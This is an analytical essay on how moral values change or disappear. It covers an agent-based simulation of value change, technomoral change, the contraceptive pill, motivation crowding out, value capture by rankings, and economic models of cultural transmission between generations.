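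### 7,168 imaginary societies

De Wildt and van de Poel ran the program 7,168 times with different combinations of the six settings. The number comes from a sampling scheme that Andrea Saltelli published in 2002. It begins with 512 pairs of combinations, spread over the whole range of possibilities. For each pair, the researcher then swaps one setting at a time between the two combinations, which gives two new combinations for each of the six settings. Every pair therefore leads to 14 runs, the original two and twelve variants, and

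512 × (2 × 6 + 2) = 7,168.

The variants help to show how much each setting matters, because each differs from one of the originals in that setting alone.

None of these societies corresponds to a real one. De Wildt and van de Poel did not compare their results with real-world data, so they say they cannot draw any conclusions about whether the model or the theory behind it is empirically adequate. Their article appeared in a special section of a social simulation journal, and van de Poel co-edited the section. The editorial, *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems* (Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues, 2024), classifies the model's purpose as theoretical exploration. Four of the eight models in the section used some empirical data on values, three from the European Social Survey and one from interviews. De Wildt and van de Poel's model used none.

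An early version of the model was presented at a conference in Delft in October 2021. Vetter (2021), reporting on the conference in *Changing Values, Changing Technologies*, found the presentation refreshingly practical but asked what insights for practice such a simulation could offer. De Wildt and van de Poel have a more modest aim. They think a theory of value change becomes more convincing if a model of it can reproduce patterns that we already believe in, and they chose four: that values are inevitable and stable, that societies differ in their openness to change, that moral revolutions occur, and that societies get stuck with bad technologies.

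### Short and long memories

The first pattern bears most directly on whether values can disappear. De Wildt and van de Poel reasoned that if values are useful for solving moral problems, a society that kept losing them would handle those problems badly. They tested this by comparing simulated societies with different value memories.

When value memory was below about 20, societies discovered most problems only because the problems had become too severe to miss. Above 20, they often discovered problems through values they already had, and the total severity of their problems was lower. Most of the benefit came from the first 20 points of the scale. These points can't be converted into years or generations, because the model's ticks don't correspond to a real length of time.

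The rules nearly guarantee the direction of this result. A society with the right value notices a problem when it is less severe, and a society with a longer memory has more values, so we would expect it to catch more problems early. But extra values also make more technologies unacceptable, which pushes agents towards new ones with unknown side effects. The runs show that, under these rules, the advantage of noticing problems early outweighs any such drawbacks. They also show that a fairly short memory provides most of the advantage, which one could not have predicted from the rules alone.

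De Wildt and van de Poel don't report how often a society lost a value, or whether any society lost all of them. They recorded the average number of values in each run, but tested the first pattern by the severity of the problems and the way agents discovered them. Their evidence is therefore about the consequences of a short memory.

### External shocks

To study how societies respond to shocks, de Wildt and van de Poel suddenly changed the societies' needs, much as a drought would increase the need for food or an earthquake the need for housing. They then used scenario discovery, in which researchers pick out the runs with a particular outcome and search for the settings that produced it. They added up the severity of all problems over each run, which gave an average total of around 600,000, and picked out the runs that ended above 850,000.

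They searched with PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box containing every combination of settings. It repeatedly cuts a slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of bad runs among those that remain. The method is called "patient" because each slice is thin. It ends with a smaller box that researchers can describe by a few ranges of settings.

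Here the box contained societies with a maximum need change between 2.3 and 4 and an openness to change between 0 and 31. If all combinations of these two settings were equally common, about 15 per cent would fall inside the box. The worst outcomes were concentrated among societies that were slow to change and faced large shocks, as de Wildt and van de Poel had expected.

More open societies had fewer perceived problems at any given time but more unperceived ones, and more new problems arose in them. Openness reduced the total severity of problems only slightly. De Wildt and van de Poel suggest that inventive societies keep creating problems through their new technologies, and compare this with human-induced climate change. If they are right, such societies will keep needing values, including ones they don't have yet.

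### Moral revolutions without an overthrow

De Wildt and van de Poel count a large change in the importance of values as a moral revolution if it happens quickly compared with the length of a run. They predicted that revolutions would be more likely when a society faced many or severe problems, suffered external shocks, or had few values, and the results matched all of these predictions. Societies faced an average of 7,242 moral problems before a revolution, about 31 per cent more than the general average of 5,549. Both figures are far larger than the five problems in the illustration, presumably because they add up problems over many ticks, so their absolute size may not mean much.

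These results again follow almost directly from the program's rules. A value becomes more important when the problem it addresses becomes more severe, so a society with many severe problems will tend to have large changes in its values.

Societies often had only two values just before a revolution, fewer than usual. A plausible explanation is that societies with so few values missed their problems until these crossed the higher threshold, and then had to create or strengthen the missing values quickly. If so, forgetting would make revolutions more likely, because a society that forgets quickly has fewer values when problems arise. De Wildt and van de Poel recorded the data needed to compare value memory with the frequency of revolutions, but they don't report that comparison.

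The paper's example of a moral revolution is the sexual revolution, but its model leaves out one important way a value can disappear. An agent can respond to a problem only by raising the importance of a value or introducing a new technology. It cannot decide that an existing value is mistaken, oppressive or too strict and lower its importance. The program could therefore produce the rise of sexual freedom as a value, and it could let chastity fade once the problem chastity addressed no longer occurred. But it could not represent people who turned against chastity because they thought it did harm, and such people are an important part of most accounts of moral revolutions.

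### Getting stuck with a bad technology

Lock-in, as de Wildt and van de Poel model it, is the continued use of a technology that the society's own values make unacceptable. They expected to find it where values changed and innovation was low, because a society might come to condemn a technology before it had anything to replace it with. The runs did not confirm this. Instead, lock-in occurred under three combinations of settings:

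| Innovation | Value dynamism | Value adaptation | Lock-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | A few short ones |
| High | Low | High | Several larger ones |
| Low | High | Low | Many short ones |

The bottom row fits the hypothesis fairly well, since agents there change values but seldom innovate. The middle row doesn't, because its lock-ins were larger despite high innovation. De Wildt and van de Poel explain that values adapted permanently in these societies, and it could take a long time for anyone to find a technology that suited the new values. They conclude that the results neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis. That is a fair conclusion about the hypothesis as a whole, but the runs are evidence against the idea that lock-in requires low innovation.

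Their explanation of the many short lock-ins is harder to follow. They say that a temporary change in values briefly frees a society from a lock-in, which returns when the values go back to their initial importance. But in their description of the program, value dynamism makes values more important, which can make a technology unacceptable, so one would expect the temporary change to start the lock-in and the return to normal to end it. Either sequence would produce many short lock-ins, so the table can't show which is right.

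If the second sequence is right, a society can escape lock-in without changing its technology. It keeps burning coal, and the lock-in ends because people no longer mind. Forgetting a value could have the same effect. If moral failure were measured by counting lock-ins, the count would show an improvement even though the society polluted as much as before. Total severity is a better measure because it doesn't depend on what the society currently values.

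The program also leaves out the most familiar kind of lock-in, in which people keep using a poor technology when a better one is available, as typists do with the QWERTY keyboard. De Wildt and van de Poel think this is probably because their agents always prefer an acceptable technology to an unacceptable one. They could change that assumption without giving up the pragmatist account.

### Whether the runs make values inevitable

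De Wildt and van de Poel conclude from the runs on value memory that values in most societies are more or less "inevitable" and rather stable, adding that "otherwise, societies may not persist". They consider it a strength that the model reproduces this pattern "without assuming it in advance".

A footnote in the article gives the history of this claim. Their original list had seven phenomena. They kept lock-in and moral revolutions, and combined three others under the heading of openness. They dropped moral progress and the plurality of values, which would have needed a different model. They added the inevitability and stability of values only when the model turned out to let values disappear, an outcome they thought undesirable.

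They deserve credit for saying so, and there is nothing wrong with learning from a model's unexpected behaviour. But the order of events weakens the claim. They found that values could disappear in the model, and then looked for a way to reconcile this with the belief that every society has some. They had not set out to test whether the model would reproduce the stability of values. They could also have treated the disappearance as a prediction and asked whether anything like it happens in real societies.

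The pattern to be explained is that societies always have fairly stable values. The reconciliation replaces this with the hypothesis tested in the simulation, that societies without stable values handle their moral problems badly. Even if that is true, it shows only that stable values are useful, and people lack many useful things. Plenty of households, for example, have no savings, although savings help households cope with emergencies.

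Useful values are inevitable only if something leads societies to keep them. At least two things could do this. Societies with short memories might collapse or lose out to their neighbours, eventually leaving only those with long memories, as in the competition Morris's theory describes. Or people might learn from a disaster that they had forgotten something important, and take more trouble to pass it on next time.

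The article describes neither process. The user sets the value memory before the run, and nothing that happens to the society changes it. Severity stops at 10 for each problem, and no rule makes a society perish if its problems become too severe. A society with a value memory of 5 seems to last as long as one with a value memory of 80, but is worse off. A forgetful society also cannot lose out to its neighbours, because, as de Wildt and van de Poel acknowledge, they do not model interactions between societies with different values. Their suggestion that societies without stable values may not persist is therefore a hypothesis about the real world, and the only evidence the runs provide for it is that such societies have more severe problems.

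The closing discussion states the result more cautiously, limiting it to societies with "a certain minimal value memory". This version is more accurate but much less impressive. A society that remembers its values for long enough will of course keep them, and the question was why it should have such a memory.

A modest extension of the program could test the stronger claim. A researcher could simulate many societies at once, give each a different value memory, and let those with the most severe problems copy a more successful neighbour or drop out. If the average memory rose over time, that would be some evidence that useful values tend to last. The existing results suggest it might not rise far, however. Most of the benefit comes from the first 20 points of value memory, so a society at 25 would gain little from remembering longer and would face little competitive pressure to do so. Such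 societies would nearly always have some values, but they could still forget a particular value if the problem it addresses did not recur for long enough.

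## How technology, markets and measurement push values aside

In de Wildt and van de Poel's simulation, a society loses a value mostly through neglect, after the problem it addresses stops occurring. People also set values aside while the problem persists. This can happen because honouring the value has become too burdensome, or because something easier achieves most of the same result. Philosophers have collected many such cases in their study of technomoral change, meaning changes in moral beliefs and practices that a technology helps cause. Economists and philosophers have made similar claims about prices and scores.

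### What happens to truth and trust

Danaher and Sætra (2022), in *Technology and moral change*, start from two assumptions. People have many values, and they have too little time and attention to pursue them all, so anyone who pursues one gives up something of another. A technology that alters the terms of these trade-offs can therefore alter how much people care about each value. Danaher and Sætra describe four ways in which this happens:

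| What changes | Truth | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Disinformation makes it harder to find out what is true | Machines cheaply provide help that people once had to get from someone they trusted |
| Substitutes | People pursue group loyalty or peace of mind instead | People rely on machines instead of trusting one another |
| Scarcity | Some people prize true beliefs more because they are hard to get | Trusting a person when a machine is available shows more respect |
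| Gatekeepers | Experts who can detect fakes gain power | Banks and professionals lose power to those who control the technology |

On their account, a community values truth if its members want true beliefs and agree on some procedure for checking them. Digital technology can weaken both. The volume of information and the quality of fakes overwhelm the old ways of checking, while online platforms promote whatever holds people's attention. Most people's commitment to truth was already weak, since they tend to look for reasons to keep the beliefs they have. If the truth becomes harder to find and comfortable falsehoods become easier to hold on to, more people will settle for beliefs that make them feel good or help them fit in.

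Danaher and Sætra expect this to affect the values that support the search for truth, such as free speech and accountability. People may care less about these values, or keep them for new reasons. They might come to value free speech as a way to form an identity, and accountability as a way to shame those who break with the group. Someone could then defend free speech as warmly as John Stuart Mill did without sharing his concern for whether it helps people discover the truth.

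Danaher and Sætra's example for trust is a visitor to a foreign city who needs directions. Such a visitor once had to decide which stranger to ask, but can now look at a phone. They distinguish this reliance on the phone from trust, which usually involves expecting goodwill or integrity from someone and so expresses respect for them. Reliance provides most of the practical benefits of trust without the respect. They suggest that people who get used to reliance may come to see trust as unnecessary.

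A substitute for a value may also turn out to depend on that value. Promoters of blockchains, shared digital ledgers that record payments without a bank, have called them "trust-free", but critics reply that users now have to trust whoever controls the software.

Scarcity works against the other mechanisms. When truth becomes harder to find, the extra effort is a reason to give up on it, but its rarity may make people value it more. Danaher and Sætra think both reactions occur, with many people giving up truth for other things and some online communities deliberately pursuing it. This is plausible, but almost any outcome would fit the theory unless someone can predict who will react in which way.

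Danaher and Sætra offer these cases as plausible scenarios, not predictions, and much of the evidence is indirect. One series of studies they cite, by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, found that discrimination by an algorithm outrages people less than discrimination by a human. Danaher and Sætra attribute this to a belief that algorithms are unbiased. If so, people can value fairness as much as ever and still not protest when an algorithm treats someone unfairly, because they don't recognise the treatment as unfair.

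Technology can also strengthen a value. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that car salespeople became more honest once customers could look up prices online. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, add the case of a girl in a strict religious community. She might once have broken the rules among friends without anyone else knowing, but now any of them may have a phone with a camera. In both cases, technology makes it riskier to violate the value. The salespeople may have become more honest without caring more about honesty.

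### Moral routines

Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, follows Dewey in treating morality as largely a matter of routine, which most people follow without weighing its drawbacks. There is already something wrong with a man who needs careful reflection to decide not to kill an annoying colleague. Swierstra calls this unreflective morality "cold". It becomes "hot" ethics, open to discussion and revision, when people stop sharing a norm, when norms conflict, or when a new technology makes possible something the routine did not account for. The discussion may produce a new routine, or defenders of the old one may win.

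Routines also depend on sanctions, which a technology can remove. Swierstra gives the example of a capsule of artificial blood that lets a bride simulate virginity on her wedding night. When it reached the Middle East, a religious authority objected that it would encourage illicit sex. The capsule does let a woman who has broken the rule escape punishment, but only by making her husband and relatives believe she kept it. Swierstra leaves open whether the capsule undermines the value of virginity or prolongs it. It could do both if fewer women follow the rule in private while the value keeps its public standing.

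A technology can also remove the situation in which people used to exercise a value such as acceptance. Parents of a child born with a severe disability once had no choice but to accept it as fate or the will of God, and some later felt that the experience had enriched their lives. Embryo testing has given some prospective parents a choice. Those who decline the test can still welcome the child, but they can't accept the child's condition as fate in quite the same way, and other people may ask them to justify their decision. This is one of Swierstra's better candidates for a real loss, because parents can't restore the old situation by declining the test. But it affects only one application of the value, since people still have to accept accidents, ageing and most illnesses.

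In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) think that some technologies cause so much moral turmoil because people no longer know which values apply or how to apply them. They doubt that disturbed routines explain this turmoil. People can change their routines with little fuss, as when someone moves from the country to the city and gets used to a new way of life. A technology that nobody has used yet can also unsettle people so much that they hold to their values more firmly. And new routines can develop alongside old ones, as rival ideas of privacy did around Google Glass.

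If technology can make a value disappear, it seems more likely to do so by quietly changing people's routines than by causing a public controversy. A controversy gives the value's supporters a chance to defend it, but people who don't notice they are dropping a value have no reason to object.

### The contraceptive pill

The pill is usually said to have changed sexual morality by making sex less risky. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates by the economists Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner that effective contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85 per cent to less than 5 per cent. This removed one of the main reasons for the taboo on sex before marriage.

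*From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) presents an economic model of how better contraception weakens the norm against premarital sex. Parents in the model want the best for their children, but teaching them to avoid premarital sex takes time and effort. Churches and states also stigmatise premarital sex, partly to limit what they spend on charity for children born outside marriage. As contraception improves, parents, churches and states all have less reason to instil the norm. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also conclude that poorer parents warn their daughters less than other parents do, because these daughters have less to lose from a birth outside marriage. In the model, the norm can weaken without anyone deciding that it is mistaken, because adults put less effort into teaching it.

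The change in sexual morality was much broader than this model can explain. In Swierstra's account of the Netherlands before the pill, sex was for married couples and for having children, people guarded women's sexuality more closely than men's, and marital rape seemed a logical and legal impossibility. A few decades later, women's sexual autonomy was a firm moral principle and marital rape was a crime. A lower risk of pregnancy doesn't explain why a husband should need his wife's consent. Swierstra points out that the pill could weaken a woman's position in a patriarchal marriage, because she could no longer refuse sex by citing the risk of pregnancy.

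People also needed ideas to interpret what the pill made possible. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that concepts such as reproductive autonomy shape a technology's moral effects. If women see the pill as a means to autonomy, it can support demands that have little to do with avoiding pregnancy.

Van de Poel, drawing on an article by the Dutch researcher Evert Ketting, notes that technology for casual sex was not new, because condoms had existed since the Middle Ages. Personal values were also already shifting, which fits the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's claim that people in richer societies increasingly value freedom and autonomy. The pill was easier to ask for than earlier contraceptives. It carried less of a taboo because women took it independently of having sex, and sometimes for medical reasons. By 1976, 40 per cent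 of Dutch women were using it, and van de Poel doubts that all of them wanted a looser sexual morality.

Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones often failed, and they did not want to add to the number of abortions. Once a reliable pill was available, the same concern became a reason to prescribe it. By acting on this concern, which was itself part of traditional sexual morality, the doctors helped to weaken another part of that morality.

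Van de Poel reports that the abortion rate still barely changed, because people who expected to plan their children were less willing to accept an accidental pregnancy. Nickel and colleagues cite the same article by Ketting but say the pill reduced abortions in many countries.

The pill made affairs safer too, yet large majorities of Americans still tell pollsters that it is wrong for a married person to have one. Reducing the harm that comes from violating a value weakens the value mainly when that harm was the reason for having it. The risk of pregnancy had been a large part of the case against premarital sex, so lowering it could do a lot of damage to chastity. It did less damage to fidelity because contraception doesn't make an affair less of a betrayal.

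### Groups that changed differently

Nickel's objection that many evangelicals and African Americans did not follow the standard story also applies to other groups. Many Catholics softened their opposition to contraception during the 1960s, while those with more authority in the Church tended to oppose it even for married couples. Some doctors argued that the pill was not a medical treatment because women took it for social reasons. Black American women who wanted contraception faced not only the history of coercion but also Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. In 1975, many country music stations refused to play Loretta Lynn's song "The Pill", but it still became a top-five hit.

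Nickel calls this differential value change, in which two or more groups in a society change their values in substantially different ways. He uses the term emergent value change for cases like the Californian teenager, who took up new values online without giving up old ones. It is most likely among young people, whose values have not yet settled, and in somewhat insulated niches. Conflict may come only later, when people have to reconcile the niche with the rest of their lives. For example, employees increasingly accept software that monitors them at work but would not accept it at home, which becomes a problem when they work from home.

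If emergent change is common, the rise of a new value is poor evidence that an old one has gone. Suppose teenagers come to value openness online. Their parents may value discretion as much as before, and the teenagers may also value it offline. Discretion would disappear only if people no longer passed it on for any part of life. Nickel grants that his categories still need testing against historical cases, but his point is a fair warning against inferring from the rise of sexual freedom that chastity has disappeared.

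### Whether anything disappears

Danaher makes a more general argument in *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024), an essay on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He thinks values are never settled, because each can vary in two ways. People can understand a value differently, for example by taking freedom to mean that nobody interferes with them or that nobody has the power to. They can also rank it differently against other values. A technology can affect both, by making one understanding of a value easier to achieve or by changing the value's priority. Generative AI, for example, might make equality of opportunity achievable by helping less skilled workers most. If it instead takes over the desirable jobs, equality of opportunity might become unachievable, and people may turn to equality of outcome.

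Danaher illustrates how much values can change by noting that Schwartz's ten basic values can be ranked in 3,628,800 (10!) ways. But re-ranking removes no value from the list, and reinterpreting a value keeps at least its name. Danaher's argument therefore shows that values are always open to change, but not that they can always disappear.

His cases fit this pattern. In the scenario about truth, people rank it below loyalty and comfort, but someone who gives up truth for comfort may still want it when they can have both. In the case of free speech, people reinterpret the value. Trust comes closer to disappearing, since Danaher and Sætra imagine people discarding it, but even they expect some people to value trust in humans more as machines make it less necessary.

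Danaher also mentions the view that surveillance and digital convenience have made privacy almost obsolete, because most people seem willing to trade it away. That is weak evidence, since people often trade things they value. It would be stronger evidence if they no longer minded when someone took their private information and gave them nothing in return.

Swierstra explains why so many cases end in demotion. He describes morality as a force field in which norms and values compete, and a technology can change how strongly each one pulls and how many people feel it. In his view, people mostly agree on which values matter and disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. But he also says that the prohibition on masturbation has lost virtually all its force, so a norm or value can apparently lose almost all its influence. The prohibition is a norm, though, and someone who finds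 it ridiculous may still admire self-control.

Values could still disappear. Danaher accepts that particular societies have specific values beyond any list of basic ones, and those are the most likely to disappear.

### Fines and payments

Money can also substitute for a value if people come to think that paying excuses them from acting well. A payment or penalty then weakens the moral motive it was meant to reinforce, an effect economists call motivation crowding out.

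The best-known evidence is an experiment in Haifa that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents at ten day-care centres sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks, the researchers only counted the late parents. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of ten shekels, a little under three dollars, for arriving ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at the six centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed at its new level for the remaining four weeks.

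On the usual interpretation, parents had felt that it was wrong to keep a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. After the fine ended, they still treated the extra time as a service, but one that was now free. This would be a loss of standing, since a parent who has paid for lateness no longer owes anyone an apology.

Gneezy and Rustichini also consider an explanation of these results that doesn't require any change in values. Before the fine, parents did not know how the centre would respond if they were often late, and it might have refused to keep their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still believed this after the fine ended. The researchers counted late arrivals, and we can't tell from those counts what parents thought about being late. Even if parents did stop feeling guilty towards the teachers,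 they may still have been punctual for their friends.

Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility in their community. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the question included an offer of compensation. If people had only weighed costs and benefits, the money should have increased support. The offer apparently weakened the idea that accepting the facility was a civic duty, although some residents may have taken it as a sign that the facility was dangerous.

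Payment does not always backfire. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying for blood would discourage people from giving it. In *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field evidence on 19 incentives and found that 18 increased donations. This is good evidence against the prediction that rewards reduce the supply of blood, but weaker evidence about motives. A gift card could put off some existing donors while attracting a larger number of new ones, or change what regular donors think they are doing without changing how often they give.

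### Living with markets

Markets might weaken moral values in general by getting people used to buying and selling. Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) tested this in *Morals and Markets* by offering participants money to let a laboratory mouse die. When participants decided alone, 46 per cent accepted ten euros. When buyers and sellers bargained over the mouse, more than 70 per cent of sellers agreed to let it die for ten euros or less.

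Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) challenged this result in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* The traders in the original experiment had made decisions over several rounds, while the individuals had decided only once. When Bartling and his colleagues let individuals decide repeatedly too, their moral behaviour also declined. They conclude that repetition rather than the market caused the difference.

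A much larger project, *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023) by Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues, combined 45 experiments that different research teams designed to answer the same question. Across about 18,000 participants, competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average, although the results varied considerably between designs. All these experiments are short, so they can show that people act against a value in a market but not that a society has lost it.

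In *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke compared the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities gave more prominence in their folklore to trust, helping others, universal moral values, and emotions such as guilt and shame. Groups near old trade routes show a similar pattern, which is tentative evidence that markets caused some of the difference. Folklore reflects what a community talked about, so it is better evidence of a value's public standing than of how people behaved. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if markets generally destroyed moral values.

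### When a number replaces a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another kind of substitution in *Value Capture* (2024). A person has a rich value, such as health or understanding, which she may not have fully worked out. She then enters a setting that offers a simplified version of it, usually a number. Value capture occurs when the simplified version comes to dominate her reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about her step count even when rest would do her more good.

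The number is tempting because it is clear, easy to compare and easy to justify to others. Nguyen worries that people who adopt it let whoever designed the measure decide what they care about, even though the designer could not take their particular lives into account.

Value capture differs from responding to an incentive. Suppose a dean thinks a league table is silly but tries to climb it because her budget depends on it. She still has her own view of a good education. Her values would be captured if she came to believe that being a better school means ranking higher.

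Nguyen takes the example of law school rankings from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, and it is a good test of whether capture makes a value disappear. American law schools used to pursue different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. After *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking the schools, many applicants chose the highest-ranked school that admitted them, and schools redirected money and effort towards what the ranking formula counted. Some of this is capture and some is ordinary incentive, since a graduate of a higher-ranked school may get a better job.

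In November 2022, Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would stop cooperating with the ranking, and many others followed. Yale complained that the formula discouraged schools from supporting students who wanted careers in public-interest law. After decades of rankings, schools could still publicly appeal to a value that the formula left out and expect people to understand. Public service had lost influence over decisions, but people still largely respected it. These schools also risked little by protesting, because applicants would want to go to Yale whatever its rank.

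Applicants may have lost more than the schools did. A dean who remembers her school's purpose can compare the ranking with it, but a student who has looked at rankings since he was sixteen may never have formed his own view of legal education. In that case, the value failed to develop rather than being abandoned.

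## How values pass between generations, and when they die out

Any value can disappear without anyone giving it up, because everyone who holds it will die and the young may not learn it. For example, a law student who has followed law school rankings since he was sixteen may never learn what his teachers think a legal education is for. If all students are like him, the teachers' view disappears when the last of those teachers dies. Whether a value survives therefore depends on whom the young learn from. In de Wildt and van de Poel's program, values belong to the society as a whole, so a single setting, value memory, represents all this learning. Other researchers have modelled teaching and copying directly.

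### Fading without a change of mind

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), Inglehart suggested that basic priorities in rich countries were changing because younger generations had grown up in different conditions from older ones. He used surveys from six West European societies. He later recalled in *Changing Values among Western Publics* that the oldest respondents overwhelmingly put economic and physical security first, which he calls materialist values. Younger respondents were more likely to emphasize autonomy and self-expression, which he calls postmaterialist values.

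Inglehart (2007) explains the difference with two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to what they need and lack, so the hungry care most about food, and the well fed turn to belonging, esteem and intellectual satisfaction. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in and do not adjust quickly afterwards. Together, the hypotheses imply that a society can grow rich in twenty years but take much longer to change its values, because that change happens as one generation replaces another.

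Support for a value can fall across a society even if no adult ever changes their mind. Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of people born before 1950 count thrift among their most important values, against 20 per cent of those born later, and that these views stay fixed throughout adulthood. If adults' ages are spread evenly over sixty years, support for thrift among adults begins to fall when people born in 1950 reach adulthood. It then drops by one percentage point a year for sixty years, from 80 to 20 per cent.

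A gap between old and young in a single survey doesn't prove that values are changing from one generation to the next, since people might become more materialist with age. Surveys repeated over decades help to distinguish these explanations, and Inglehart found that the younger cohorts did not turn materialist as they grew older.

The cause of the gap is more doubtful. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, analysed European survey data and found that economic security in people's formative years had no significant effect on their later values. Education explained why younger cohorts were more postmaterialist, and the only economic conditions that affected people's values were those at the time of the interview. If they are right, generational replacement can still change a society's values, because most people finish their education young and later generations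 have had more of it. But adults would also be adjusting their priorities to the present economy, which would be unexpected under the socialisation hypothesis.

Inglehart's surveys record how people rank their priorities. Someone who ranks free speech above stable prices still cares about prices, so the change he describes is a fall in a value's rank, not its disappearance. The scarcity hypothesis also implies that the change can be reversed, since a generation that grew up poor would put security first again.

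### A model of parents and strangers

Generational replacement removes a value only if young people stop learning it from anyone. The biologists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman built a simple model of how values are passed on in 1981. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, the economists Bisin and Verdier (2001) added parents who decide how much effort to put into passing on their values.

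Everyone in the model holds either value A or value B, and every parent has one child. A parent with value A passes it on directly with probability *d*_A. If that fails, the child copies an adult chosen at random from the whole society. The same process applies to parents with value B, who pass it on directly with probability *d*_B.

Let *q* be the share of adults who hold A. The child of an A parent ends up with B only if direct teaching fails and the child then copies someone who holds B. Such children make up *q*(1 − *d*_A)(1 − *q*) of the new generation. By the same reasoning, (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*_B)*q* of the new generation have a B parent but end up with A. Subtracting A's losses from its gains gives the change in its share per generation:

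Δ*q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*_A − *d*_B).

Suppose first that the efforts are fixed, at 0.2 for A parents and 0.6 for B parents. The change is −0.4*q*(1 − *q*), which is negative at every share between 0 and 1. A value that begins with half the society falls to 40 per cent after one generation, 10 per cent after five and about 1 per cent after ten. Starting with a larger share only delays this. A would still die out if A parents succeeded most of the time but B parents did slightly better, for example with efforts of 0.7 and 0.8.

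Bisin and Verdier think that fixed efforts are unrealistic. Teaching costs parents time, school fees or a house in the right neighbourhood, and they will spend less on it if their child is likely to pick up the value anyway. Direct teaching makes a difference only when the child would otherwise have copied someone with the other value. For an A parent, the chance of that is 1 − *q*. If *v* measures how much the parent would prefer a child who shares A, and an effort of *d* costs *d*²/2, the best effort is

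*d*_A = *v*(1 − *q*).

Bisin and Verdier call *v* the parent's "cultural intolerance". They assume that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning that they love their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own values.

Now suppose A parents have an intolerance of 0.2 and B parents have an intolerance of 0.6, so that *d*_A = 0.2(1 − *q*) and *d*_B = 0.6*q*. These are equal when 0.2 = 0.8*q*, so A settles at 25 per cent. A recovers if it falls below that share, because A parents then try harder than B parents, and declines if it rises above it, because they then try less hard. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) gives the general formula, in which the share where A settles is its holders' intolerance divided by the sum of both intolerances.

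At the resting point, both kinds of parent pass on their value directly only 15 per cent of the time, and 64 per cent of A parents' children end up with B. An equal number of children from B families end up with A, so a value can last indefinitely even though most families that hold it fail to pass it on.

Bisin and Verdier also describe the opposite case, under the heading "It takes a village to raise a child". A parent's effort works only if the child also meets a stranger who shares the parent's value, so teaching is least effective for parents whose value is rare, who need it most. With the same intolerances of 0.2 and 0.6, their equations give a tipping point at 75 per cent. Value A takes over the society if it starts above that share and dies out if it starts below.

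| How parents teach | Start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effort | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| More effort when outnumbered | 50% | 45% | 34% | 28% | 25% |
| Effort needs support from outsiders | 50% | 49% | 43% | 35% | 0% |

After ten generations, or about 250 years, the value that will eventually disappear because it lacks outside support has more adherents than the one that will survive. A historian who knew only the population shares could easily misjudge which value was in danger.

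A value can also die out because the people who hold it are tolerant. Bisin and Verdier's survey describes a model by Jiabin Wu and Hanzhe Zhang with two extreme ideologies and a moderate one between them. If parents at each extreme mind their child adopting the opposite extreme at least twice as much as becoming a moderate, they try so hard to pass on their own ideology that the moderates eventually disappear. Moderate parents have less reason to try, since their children's views can't end up very far from their own.

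In other models in the survey, children blend their parents' values with those around them, and everyone converges on the same intermediate strength. The strictest form of a value can therefore disappear without anyone abandoning the value itself. The more recent model in *Economics of Cultural Change* (2025) also lets people switch groups. It has three possible long-run results: a single trait, two groups that mix, or two groups that live apart.

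The formula gives an odd result if B is mere indifference to A. Indifferent parents presumably make no effort to keep their children indifferent, so *d*_B is zero, and A spreads to everyone as long as its holders make any effort to teach it. It is implausible that a little teaching could make a whole society chaste, for example. The result depends on the assumption that children copy at random, and are as ready to take up a demanding value from a stranger as to drop it. The model therefore suits rival values, such as two religions, better than a value that people neglect.

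### Whether minorities try harder

The 25 per cent result depends on parents making more effort when they are outnumbered. The best evidence for this comes from religion. In *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (2004), Bisin, Giorgio Topa and Verdier fitted the model to American data on marriage and upbringing. The patterns made sense if Protestants, Catholics and Jews strongly preferred children of their own faith and made an effort to raise them in it, including by marrying within the faith. Danny Cohen-Zada reported in 2006 that American Catholics used religious schools less where Catholics were a larger share of the population, as one would expect if parents choose these schools partly to protect their children from outside influence.

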